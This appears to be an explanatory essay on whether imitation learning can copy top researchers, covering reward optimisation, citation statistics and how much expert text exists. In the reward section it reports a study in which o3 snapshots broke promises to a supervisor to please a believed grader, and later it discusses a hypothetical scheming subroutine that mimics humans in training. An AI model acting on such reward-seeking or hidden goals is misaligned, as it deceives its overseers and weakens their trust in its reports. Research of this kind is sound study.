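# Can imitation learning reproduce the ability of the best researchers, or only average competence?

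## What would it mean to imitate a top researcher, and why try?

In imitation learning, developers collect recorded examples of people doing a task, called demonstrations, and train a model to produce what a person would produce in the same situation. The training does not score how good the result is. Large language models begin this way. A base model, a language model trained only to predict text, in effect imitates everyone who wrote that text.

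Some hopeful plans for advanced AI would use imitation learning to build systems that do hard research, especially research into keeping more powerful AI systems safe. Their proponents usually imagine imitating someone careful and very able. Few people fit that description, and most of the text that models learn from comes from others. So it matters a lot whether imitation can reach the level of the best researchers or stops at ordinary competence.

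### What an imitator learns

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the aim of imitation learning as approximating an expert's policy, the rule (usually with some chance in it) by which the expert picks an action in each situation. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the developer adjusts the model to maximise the sum of log π(action | situation) over all the recorded actions, where π is the probability the model gave to what the expert did. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same description applies to language models, with the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action.

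Suppose 1,000 researchers each met the same odd reading in an experiment, and 950 blamed the instrument and carried on, while 50 followed the reading up and found something new. If a model gives probability p to carrying on, its score under this objective is 950 log p + 50 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.95. The best possible imitator therefore ignores the odd reading 95% of the time. Training cannot favour the 50, because the score does not depend on which choice was better.

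Rohatgi and colleagues give the general result, which holds for any measure of quality that runs from 0 to 1. If the model is flexible enough to represent the demonstrators' behaviour, its average quality is at least theirs minus the distance between its probability distribution and theirs, and that distance shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate. This is good news when the data come from a single excellent demonstrator. The same inequality, applied to one minus the quality measure, shows that the imitator's average also cannot exceed the demonstrators' average by more than that distance. If the demonstrators vary in ability, that average covers all of them, not only the best.

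The match still holds in each situation, though. If the text shows that a strong researcher is at work, the ideal imitator continues as a strong researcher would, and some of the methods below depend on this. Without such evidence in the text, expectations are modest. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that imitators are not generally meant to outperform the expert, and warn that they can pick up flaws from the demonstrations.

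### Why not simply reward good research?

The obvious alternative to imitation is reward optimisation, which raises the probability of outputs that score well on some measure. The usual method is reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) compares the two objectives. In imitation, the dataset contains responses and the model learns to make them likely. In reinforcement learning, the dataset contains only the questions. The model writes its own responses, a reward function scores each one 0 or 1, and training maximises the average score. The model can therefore produce responses that no person has written. If training rewarded new findings, a model would learn to follow up the odd reading every time.

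The worry is that a model trained on a score might also learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. A score checks only outputs, so a model can earn it either by pursuing what the developers want or by working out what the grader rewards. These look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to distinguish them. The researchers took snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned both copies (trained them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described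 a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task.

The model then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the model's honesty came, during the run, to depend much more on its beliefs about the grader. The evidence comes mostly from coding environments and from models without the safety training that released products get, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Still, it is fairly direct evidence that reward optimisation can teach a model to do what it believes its grader rewards.

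Plain imitation learning doesn't reward a model for pleasing a judge. A good imitator would presumably still flatter reviewers about as often as the people in its data do.

### The hopeful case

The simplest version of the plan is to give willing, level-headed people tasks and material on a computer, record what they type, and train a model until it types what they would have typed. The model then runs in their place, much faster than they can think and in as many copies as the hardware allows.

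*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that imitating humans is probably safe because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. A model that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any person and easy to distinguish from one. An advanced imitator is assumed to imitate well, so it should be unlikely to behave this way. The optimisation that makes the model stronger also makes it harder to distinguish from a human.

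Most of their paper answers objections. One, from David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a learner that favours simple explanations might learn the former and act dangerously as a result. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all of its data, and that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like optimal planning. They also consider a dataset containing only actions that happen to be optimal, but doubt that anyone could build one, since humans in general cannot recognise which actions are optimal.

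Another objection is that the network might contain a scheming subroutine that copies humans during training and pursues its own ends afterwards. The reply is that during training such a subroutine would have nothing to do except approve the output of whatever part of the network computes human behaviour, and training would tend to replace it with something simpler. Those who give this reply concede that it depends on the design of the network and is not conclusive. The core argument also requires the imitation to be good, so it applies less well to a half-trained model that has learned to plan like a human but has not yet learned human restraint.

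Cohen and Hutter don't specify whom the model imitates. Their argument doesn't depend on the choice, because neither a clerk nor a Fields medallist has taken over the world. But because the argument applies equally well to both, we can't use it to judge whether the resulting system would be useful for research.

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets the goal of safely automating alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Following Jan Leike, he calls this milestone an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). He thinks it would be useful because human researchers are scarce and slow, while AI capabilities may soon advance at the speed of automated labour. He argues that building an alignment MVP should be no harder than building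 a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would qualify as one. Once an alignment MVP exists, the remaining work can go at least as well as it would have with humans alone, and much faster.

Imitation is one of the routes Carlsmith considers, though he rests more of his optimism on automating experimental work first. He turns to imitation because some alignment research is conceptual, which means that nobody can check it by experiment or formal proof, and people can only think about it and argue. Human judgement has a weak record there, so a reward based on it would be weak too. A model that copied a trusted researcher, whom he calls Bob, might avoid this problem. If training on enough of Bob's output gave a model that worked at Bob's level, and if people could trust it to act like Bob even where they could not check the results, that would be a fast path to the goal, "assuming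 that Bob is a top-human-expert alignment researcher".

Carlsmith makes this assumption explicit but does not claim that it will hold. He calls it "a very open question" whether such imitation works in principle, or in practice given how much Bob-data exists, and he observes elsewhere that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts. He also notes, about the goal in general, that researchers disagree about which alignment research is good. This makes it harder to choose Bob, because the choice requires some of the same judgement that imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

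### Three things one might copy

"Imitating Bob" could mean reproducing his finished outputs, his judgement, or the process by which he discovers things over months. Each requires different records of his work.

A researcher's finished papers, proofs and programs are text, so a model can train on them directly. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish demonstrations, which record both the situation and the action taken, from observations, which show only the states the expert passed through and leave the learner to infer the actions. A published paper is a very limited observation because it shows only the rough endpoint of a project.

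Bob's judgement consists of his choices about what to do next, such as which problem to take on, whether to follow up an odd reading, and when to give up on an approach. Research taste is the part of judgement used to decide, before the results are known, which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. A model could in principle have Bob's judgement but be unable to carry out a project, much as a retired scientist can still give excellent advice. To learn that judgement by imitation, the model would need many records of Bob's choices, with enough context to show his alternatives. Under the Bob proposal, this information would have to come from his outputs alone, because Carlsmith specifies that the training would not have direct access to Bob's thoughts.

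The process of discovery is longer and messier. It includes the failed attempts and what Bob learned from each, so he knows things in month six that he did not know in month one. (Whether an imitator could keep learning in this way is disputed.) Length alone also makes imitation harder. A model trained to imitate a human driver can make a small steering error that puts it in a position the human was never in, and from there it tends to err more. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when a model is not flexible enough to represent its demonstrator exactly, the error of ordinary next-token training can grow with the length of the sequence, and that in the worst case no objective that adds up losses token by token avoids this. A months-long project is a very long sequence, though their result does not establish how severe the problem is for any actual language model.

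### From plain imitation to reward

Several mixed methods fall between copying everybody and optimising a score. The rough outline below applies each one to the odd reading described above.

1. Plain imitation trains on all the records as they stand. The model follows up the odd reading 5% of the time.
2. Imitation of selected data puts a judge in front of the training. The judge keeps the good records and throws away the others. If the judge picks out exactly the right 50, the model follows up every time.
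3. Conditioning on a label keeps all 1,000 records but attaches something to each, such as a rating or the author's name. At the time of use, one asks for what people with a high rating, or with Bob's name, would do.
4. Imitation plus search leaves the trained model alone and looks ahead through possible continuations at the time of use, choosing by their estimated value. Twenty independent samples would include at least one follow-up about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), but something still has to recognise it as the better move.
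5. Imitation of a reward-trained teacher uses reinforcement learning to produce one capable system and then trains another to copy its recorded behaviour. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a method called RLDG that does this, passing the skills of specialist robot controllers to a generalist. Cost is one attraction. According to *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research assistants, collecting expert examples by hand is laborious and hard to scale, so developers often train smaller models on the successful work of stronger ones.
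6. Direct reward optimisation trains the model on the score itself.

On a strict reading of the definition, only plain imitation and conditioning on a label that carries no score, such as a name, clearly count as imitation learning. Researchers disagree about training on selected data, because it can also be described as reinforcement learning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives an objective that multiplies each example's log-probability by its reward and drops negative examples. If every remaining reward is set to 1, the formula becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the examples that were kept. Qin and Springenberg (2025) state their position in their title, *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. *On the Generalization of SFT* goes further and finds a problematic implicit reward structure even in standard fine-tuning. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) had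 already described the relation from the other direction in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*.

What counts as imitation is partly a question of terminology, but it matters for the safety argument, which assumes that the model copies things humans do. Human records that a judge has filtered still meet that condition, since a person did everything in them. The argument weakens when the model generates its own examples, a filter keeps the best, and the cycle repeats, because each round can move the model further from anything in the human record. Search has a milder version of this problem, since it may choose a sequence of steps that hardly anyone would take, even if a person might take each one.

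Copying a teacher that was itself trained by reward is hard to classify. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis allow the expert to be "human or otherwise", so by their definition it can count as imitation. They distinguish imitation from knowledge distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of its chosen actions, but they include a method that infers the expert's goals and then uses reward to train the student on them. For Cohen and Hutter's argument, however, how the teacher was trained matters more than how the student is trained. A student that faithfully copied the late o3 snapshot would presumably also copy its deference to the grader.

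## How much better are the best researchers, and why?

The more the best researchers outperform competent ones, the more a system would lose by imitating the competent ones. Most attempts to measure this gap use counts of papers or citations, because both are easy to collect. The gap is very large by either count, but researchers disagree about how much of it comes from ability.

### How unequal the counts are

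In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* from 1907 to 1916 and the contributions of physicists listed in a historical handbook. He found that the number of people who made n contributions was about 1/n² of the number who made one, and that about 60% made only one (Coile, 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*). If this inverse-square law held exactly, about 6% of authors would write ten or more papers and 0.6% would write a hundred or more.

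Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, reanalysed the chemistry data, which cover 6,891 senior authors with between 1 and 346 papers each. The best simple power law had an exponent of 1.97, very near Lotka's 2. But a curve with an extra exponential decline fitted significantly better, and it implies only about a third as many authors with exactly 100 papers as the power law does. Output was very unequal, but the most prolific authors were rarer than Lotka's law predicts.

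In *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) found 15,153,100 publishing scientists in the Scopus database for 1996–2011. Only 150,608, just under 1%, published in every year of that period. According to Physics Today (2014), this group accounted for 41% of all papers and 87% of the most highly cited ones. Those shares overstate what the group did alone, since most papers have several authors. Ioannidis suggests that many of its members may head laboratories and get coauthor credit for the projects they manage.

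Citations are also concentrated. Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* describes a study of about four million authors by Jens Peter Andersen and Mathias Wullum Nielsen. They found that the most-cited 1% received 14% of all citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015. Larger teams and more collaboration might explain part of the rise, but the researchers say this needs more study.

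Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, used Google Scholar to compare scientists within leading universities such as Princeton and Cambridge. About 10% of a university's scientists received 65% of its citations, and the less-cited half received 3%. Among world-leading scientists, the top 10% of a person's articles received on average 71% of that person's citations, and the top 1% received 30%. So citations are about as unequal among a leading scientist's own papers as among the scientists at a leading university, which shows that having a great author is not enough to make a paper highly cited.

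### How small advantages multiply

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, tried to explain the gap in a 1957 paper, *On the statistics of individual variations of productivity in research laboratories*. He found that some people in these laboratories published at least fifty times as fast as others. Their publication rates roughly followed a lognormal distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones, and whose logarithms form a bell curve.

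Shockley proposed that a researcher has to clear about eight hurdles to publish a paper:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it effectively
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. persist with the changes that the journal asks for

If a person's output is the product of how good they are at each of eight abilities, someone 50% better than a typical colleague at all eight produces 1.5⁸ times as much, or about 26 times. If the abilities are added instead, the same person produces only 1.5 times as much.

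This also explains the lognormal shape. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities, none of which dominates, tends towards a normal distribution. The logarithm of output is therefore roughly normal, so output is roughly lognormal.

In a hypothetical laboratory, each researcher scores either 1.5 or 1/1.5 on each of the eight factors, and each of the 256 possible combinations occurs once. The median researcher has four high scores and four low ones, and produces 1 unit. The best researcher produces 25.6. The top nine people, 3.5% of the staff, produce 24% of the total, and the top 37 produce more than half, even though nobody is exceptional on any single factor. If people who are good at one factor also tend to be good at the others, very high and very low output become even more common.

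In this model, a single weakness can offset most of a researcher's strengths. Someone 50% better than a typical researcher at seven hurdles but only a tenth as good at the eighth produces just 1.7 times the typical output. An imitator that copied an outlier's writing and technique but chose problems badly could likewise lose most of the outlier's advantage.

The model is plausible, but a lognormal curve is weak evidence for it. Any set of multiplied factors, including good equipment, helpful assistants and luck, would produce the same shape, so the curve need not reflect some fairly fundamental mental attribute, as Shockley thought it did. About half of his hurdles concern writing a paper and getting it accepted, which is a different skill from finding something out.

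### A stable factor times luck

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the researcher from the effect of luck. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. They measured each paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years (c₁₀).

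A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers, a pattern the researchers call the random-impact rule. Most physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. But the timing looked the same when the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, so it depended only on when people published most. The papers just before and after the best one did not do noticeably better than the rest.

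The simplest explanation would be that everyone draws from the same lottery and that productive people hold more tickets. This fails, because the physicists with the biggest hits also tended to do well on their other papers. Sinatra and colleagues therefore gave each person a constant of their own:

c₁₀ = Qᵢ × p

Here Qᵢ is a fixed number for researcher i, and p is drawn at random for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. Taking logarithms gives log c₁₀ = log Qᵢ + log p. To estimate Q, one averages the logarithms of a person's citation counts, subtracts the average of log p across everyone, and exponentiates the result. One famous paper hardly changes the estimate. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

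In the fitted distributions, the variance of log p was 0.93 and that of log Q was 0.21, so differences between people account for about 18% of the variation in the logarithm of citations. These figures imply that a typical paper by a researcher at the top 1% mark for Q gets about 2.9 times as many citations as one by the median researcher. A paper at the top 1% mark for p gets about 9.4 times as many as a median paper. Calling p "luck" is a little misleading, because it covers everything that varies between one person's papers, including how good each idea was.

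A stable factor of this size still matters over a career. According to Sinatra and colleagues, a physicist with a Q of about 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before they can expect their best one to reach 30 citations. A physicist with a Q of 10 can expect the best of 100 papers to reach 250. Doubling the number of papers adds about seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's. If Q measures something real about the person, writing more papers is a poor substitute for it. But the fitted distribution implies that only about one physicist in 700 has a Q that high, even among those whose careers had already lasted 20 years.

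Some tests also supported the model. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, estimates of Q from the first and second halves of their careers differed by no more than expected by chance. Ranking by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking by total citations, number of papers or h-index (the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each).

Later work mostly supports the broad pattern. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found the random-impact rule in every sample except the one that lined up careers by the date of tenure. It suggests that the incentives around tenure might be a reason to expect a departure from the rule. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) agrees that Q explains differences between scientists, but argues that it misses changes within a career, where a person's best works tend to come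 close together.

The balance between the two parts is less certain. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 28 creative fields, using data that included 1.2 million scientists. Luck accounted for more than half of the variance in every field. Among the sciences whose figures the paper discusses, luck's share ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in space science and astronomy, well below the 82% implied by the earlier physics sample. One possible reason is that people with very low Q left physics before they could qualify for that sample, which would make the remaining physicists look more alike.

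### Could chance alone produce this?

Critics argue that large and lasting differences in citations can arise among people of equal ability. The mechanism they usually cite is cumulative advantage, in which success makes further success more likely. Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) proposed it as the underlying explanation for Lotka's law and several similar regularities.

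Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, give a simple version in which all scientists are equally able. Each paper collects citations one at a time, and the more it has, the less likely it is to stop. In one case of their model, an uncited paper has a 1/2 chance of never being cited, a paper with one citation has a 1/3 chance of getting no more, a paper with two has a 1/4 chance, and so on. The chance of reaching at least m citations is then 1/2 × 2/3 × … × m/(m + 1), or 1/(m + 1). One paper in 100 gets at least 99 citations, and one in 1,000 gets at least 999, even though no paper is better than any other.

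That model explains why some papers do much better than others, but not why the same people keep writing the successful ones. To address this, Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, starts from earlier work that traced identical misprints through reference lists and concluded that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. He adds the assumption that people are more likely to copy a citation when its author is already well known.

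In his simulation, 1,000 equally talented scientists publish 25 papers each. The first round of citations is random. In every later round, the program picks a citation from the previous round and copies it with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the author's total citations so far. Otherwise, it tries another. One citation in ten is instead a self-citation, which goes to a random paper by the same scientist. Twenty rounds represent ten years.

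In over half of the simulation runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations were distributed among papers regardless of author, the chance would be about 0.2%. The simulated distributions also resembled those that Sinatra and colleagues had used to support the Q model. Anyone who estimated Q from the simulated data would find "talented" scientists in a population where everyone was equally talented. Simkin also found a mistake in how the original paper drew its pure-luck curve. After he corrected it, the Q model still fitted better than pure luck, but by much less.

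In Simkin's simulation, however, all the papers appear at the same moment, so there are no early and late papers to compare. It therefore can't show whether citation copying would also reproduce the random-impact rule or the stability of Q over a career. If citations depended mostly on reputation, one might expect a physicist's papers to do better after a great success, but Sinatra and colleagues saw no such rise. This counts against his explanation, though not decisively, because a new reputation could also bring citations to papers from the years just before.

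### Ability, position and momentum

There is fairly strong evidence that researchers differ in lasting ways. In *Quality versus quantity in scientific impact*, Kaur, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) compared almost a million authors with "clones". Each clone had the same number of papers as the real author, in the same years and fields, but each paper was given the citation count of a random paper from that year and field. If citations had nothing to do with the author, about 2% of people should have an h-index more than two standard deviations above the average of their clones, but 23% did, and 11% were more than two standard deviations below. The number of papers a person wrote could not explain these differences.

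Cumulative advantage could help explain the gap between the best researchers and the rest, and there is direct evidence that it operates. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites a study in which applicants who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost. The two groups were presumably of nearly equal ability at the time. Natural experiments, such as this one or the death of a star researcher, are more informative about causes than curves fitted to citation counts.

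Ibrahim and Zaki tried to separate lasting differences from momentum in the careers of about 14,000 people who publish open-source software packages. They measured success by how many other packages came to depend on a person's work. A lasting trait should make a person's works similar in impact even when they are far apart in a career, whereas the effect of momentum should fade. They fitted the correlation between works k steps apart as A + Bρᵏ, where A is the lasting part and Bρᵏ shrinks as k grows.

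In their main analysis, A, the lasting factor, was about 0.25 and made up 19% of the correlation between neighbouring works. The other 81% looked like momentum. But the researchers had filled a gap of more than two years in the data by interpolation, which makes values look smoother than they are. Without the filled-in years, the lasting share rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other. All of their analyses show a lasting factor, but its share of the correlation could be almost anywhere from a fifth to all of it.

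Even a perfectly measured lasting factor could reflect a lasting advantage other than ability, such as a job at a famous university or a large laboratory. Sinatra and colleagues say that they do not know how Q depends on education, institution or gender, and that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected such things. They found that leaving out any single collaborator made little difference to a person's Q, so it is unlikely that most high-Q physicists owed their Q to one brilliant colleague. They may still have benefited from working somewhere with many good colleagues.

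Ability probably plays some part. Even Simkin, who is sceptical of Q, points out that 27% of Abel Prize winners are among the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians, which could not happen if citation were completely random. But we cannot tell from citation records whether ability explains most of Q or only a modest part. The difference matters for imitation because a model trained on a researcher's work might acquire some of their ability, but not their reputation, funding or laboratory. It might therefore fall well short of their record even if it copied them perfectly.

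### What outliers do differently

Part of the gap may be due to ability, but there is much less evidence about what that ability consists of.

Choosing better problems is a popular explanation, and it comes first on Shockley's list. The Q model cannot distinguish this research taste from skill in carrying out a project. It assumes that everyone draws p, the potential of a project, from the same distribution, so if a physicist always picked problems twice as promising as everyone else's, the calculation would double that person's Q. Ibrahim and Zaki mention work by Liu and colleagues in which hot streaks tended to follow periods of exploration. This suggests that trying several directions may help people find good problems, though it doesn't show that exploration caused the streaks.

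A different answer comes from a story about Bell Labs, which Manson's *Bell Labs' Productivity Mystery* takes from Jon Gertner's book *The Idea Factory*. Patent lawyers there looked for something that the most productive inventors had in common. They found only that the people with the most patents often had breakfast or lunch with Harry Nyquist, an engineer who asked good questions and got them thinking. This is only an anecdote. Productive people may have sought Nyquist out, and the lawyers were looking for any shared trait, which makes a coincidence easier to find. If the story is true, some of what made these inventors exceptional happened in conversation and would be missing from their own writing.

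Persistence has somewhat better support, at least as a correlation. The 1% who published every year wrote a large share of the most-cited papers. The physicists with the biggest hits almost tripled their yearly output over their careers, while the low-impact group's output grew only modestly. But early success also brings funding and students, which make it easier to keep publishing. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post by an ecologist, presents the eight hurdles as a guide to working habits. Shockley's data do not show that people who improve at a hurdle publish more, though the advice may well be good.

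Error-checking is the quality with the least evidence, although it matters most for a plan to imitate careful people. Papers and citations measure it badly. Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack found more than 9,000 people who had published over 72 full papers in a single calendar year between 2000 and 2016. That is one paper every five days, which leaves little time to check each one thoroughly. Citations do not require much checking either. Simkin describes an invented reference in a publisher's formatting template that collected 400 citations because authors forgot to delete it. He also cites a study which found that authors treated retracted cancer research as legitimate in 92% of later citations.

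Some exceptional people hardly stand out by these measures. Simkin found only 22 of 60 Fields medallists and 6 of 22 Abel Prize winners, the holders of two leading mathematics prizes, in a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not on the list. Kaur and colleagues do better by comparing people with their clones. Their method picks out Nobel laureates such as the economist Ronald Coase, whose h-index was low because he wrote little. But it still relies on citations, and a developer who used citations to label expert work for training would partly select for fashionable fields and famous names. A researcher who abandons a draft after finding a fatal error in it also ends up with one paper fewer and gets no citations for finding the error.

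## How much exceptional research work has been written down?

There are few exceptional researchers by any definition, and even a prolific one writes very little compared with the amount of text used to train a language model. Suppose that 1,000 exceptional researchers each wrote 200 papers of 10,000 words. That makes 2 billion words, or about 2.7 billion tokens, since a token is on average about three-quarters of an English word. Their papers would make up about 0.02% of a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

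Real figures can replace most of these assumptions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the company DeepSeek on two of its models, gives corpus sizes of 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model whose developers released their training data. They gathered 972 billion tokens of academic text in 101 million documents, or about 9,600 tokens (7,200 words) per document.

*Scientific elite revisited* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) traced the careers of 545 of the 590 people who won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine between 1900 and 2016. These laureates published 93,394 papers over their careers, or about 171 each. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) used a much looser cutoff. It covered 217,097 scientists, nearly all of them in the top 2% of their subfield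 by a combination of citation measures. Their median career output was 160 published items for those with no retracted papers and 270 for the 3% with at least one.

The table below assumes 9,600 tokens per paper and a corpus of 33 trillion tokens.

| Who counts as exceptional | People | Papers each | Tokens | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science Nobel laureates, 1900–2016 | 545 | 171 | 0.9 billion | 0.003% |
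| An assumed top 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1.9 billion | 0.006% |
| An assumed top 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 19 billion | 0.06% |
| Top 2% of each subfield | 217,097 | about 164 | 340 billion | 1% |

The choice of cutoff changes the answer by a factor of almost 400, far more than any plausible error in the length of a paper would. The total in the last row is rough. Using medians as averages probably makes it too low, but counting a paper once for every listed scientist who signed it pushes it up. The top 2% is also a generous definition of exceptional, since it includes one scientist in 50.

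A stricter citation cutoff doesn't obviously select more careful people either. Ioannidis and colleagues found that 13.8% of the 1,000 highest-ranked scientists had at least one retracted paper, compared with 3.3% of the whole list. The difference may only mean that people who publish more have more chances to be wrong, and a responsible author may retract a paper after finding a mistake in it.

Leading scientists' papers are cited unevenly, which suggests that not everything an exceptional person writes is exceptional. If only the best tenth of the laureates' papers counted, the supply would fall to about 90 million tokens.

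### How much of it reaches a model

The Olmo 3 developers collected 238 million PDFs and had just over 100 million left after filtering for language, duplicates, private information and quality. They kept only English text, which would exclude the many papers that early laureates wrote in German or French. Their crawler also skipped paywalled sites. According to OpenAlex, an index of scholarly works, 31% of works published in 2015 were free to read, and 61% of those from 2024. If 31% of the laureates' papers were free to read, about 0.3 billion tokens would remain. A developer that pays publishers for access could get more.

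Developers can partly make up for scarcity by repeating good text. The Olmo 3 developers used their web pages about mathematics about four and a half times, but generally avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times because the benefit falls off quickly. They also held back some small, valuable sources for a later training stage of only 100 billion tokens. All of the laureates' papers would make up about 0.9% of a stage that size, some 300 times their share of the DeepSeek corpus. Whether this is enough depends on how often something must appear in training for a model to learn it.

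### Whose work is a paper?

A laureate's name on a paper does not mean the laureate wrote it. The chemist Jean-Marie Lehn published more than 700 papers, and he can hardly have done most of the work on all of them. In many fields the first author is the main contributor, and Li and colleagues found that laureates were first author on 45% of their prize-winning papers but 31% of their other joint papers.

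Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, used a formula that divides the credit for a paper by position in the author list. It assumes only that the shares add up to one and decline down the list, and it averages over every division that fits. With n authors, the author in position i receives

(1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

For five authors this gives about 46%, 26%, 16%, 9% and 4%. Leibel moved the second-largest share to the last author, who is often the laboratory head and usually contributes more than the middle authors. A laureate listed last of five authors would therefore get credit for about a quarter of the paper. These are shares of the work, and the laureate's share of the sentences could be much smaller.

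The median number of authors per paper rose from three in 1991 to five in 2024, according to *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025). Leibel compared researchers who began publishing in the late 1990s with those who began in the early 2010s. The later group appeared on 22% to 46% more papers in their first ten years, depending on the field, but their papers had 39% to 62% more authors. After Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the change in output per person ranged from −9% to +8%. Counting a paper once for each author overstates output more in fields with large teams. In astronomy, the average author signed about 3.4 papers in 2025, but there were only 0.3 papers per author, according to *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026).

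Crediting the laureates with a quarter of each paper would cut their total from 0.9 billion tokens to about 0.2 billion. A quarter is probably too small a share for this group, because more than half of the papers they published just before and after their prize-winning work had only one or two authors.

Researchers also write and say a lot that isn't in their papers. Suppose a laureate left two books of 100,000 words, 50 hours of recorded lectures at 9,000 words an hour, 1,000 letters or long emails of 300 words, and 500 referee reports of 600 words. These add up to 1.25 million words, about as many as in the laureate's 171 papers. Code and forum posts could add more. These numbers are guesses, and most letters and referee reports stay private, but the extra material could roughly offset the correction for co-authorship. A billion tokens is then a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for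 everything the science laureates have left.

One exceptional scientist's 171 papers come to about 1.6 million tokens. The DeepSeek-V4 models can take in a million tokens at once, so the papers would fit into two prompts.

### Records of work in progress

Most of this text describes finished work, but imitating the process of discovery would take records that people made along the way. (Some know-how appears in no document at all.)

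Archives hold such records for a few famous scientists. The Darwin Correspondence Project at Cambridge has catalogued more than 15,000 letters to and from Charles Darwin. If the letters average 300 words, they contain over three times as many words as a typical laureate's papers, or about 4.5 million. Oregon State University has put 46 of the chemist Linus Pauling's research notebooks online. These collections are valuable, but they over-represent people who became famous and kept their papers, and they often record methods that are out of date. A notebook page may also be hard to understand without the apparatus or conversation it refers to.

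Mathematicians have made some of the best public records of joint work. In 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, used his blog to invite anyone to help find a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics, and called the experiment Polymath. He and Michael Nielsen later counted about 800 comments by 27 people in 37 days, totalling about 170,000 words. The comments have names and dates, and include half-formed ideas, mistakes and other people's corrections. About 4,000 projects of that size would be needed to match the length of the laureates' published papers.

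Software projects keep much larger records. The history of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, contains more than a million changes, each with a named author. Version histories show what someone changed and when, though often not what else they considered. Open peer review supplies expert criticism, which published papers mostly lack. Some machine-learning conferences post their reviews online, and *Nature* automatically publishes referee reports with accepted papers submitted since June 2025. But reviewers usually remain anonymous, so an AI developer cannot easily pick out the reviews that exceptional researchers wrote.

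Another approach is to reconstruct the missing steps. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) built a database of 4.7 million papers, 2.8 million of them with full text, and extracted 2.77 million records, each with a problem, a challenge, a gap in earlier research, an intuition and a proposal. It then used records from 14,500 recent machine-learning papers to train a system that proposes research ideas. The "intuition" in each record is inferred from the finished paper. It may be a sensible route to the result, but it might not be the one the researchers took, and the records leave out the dead ends.

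### What AI developers pay experts to produce

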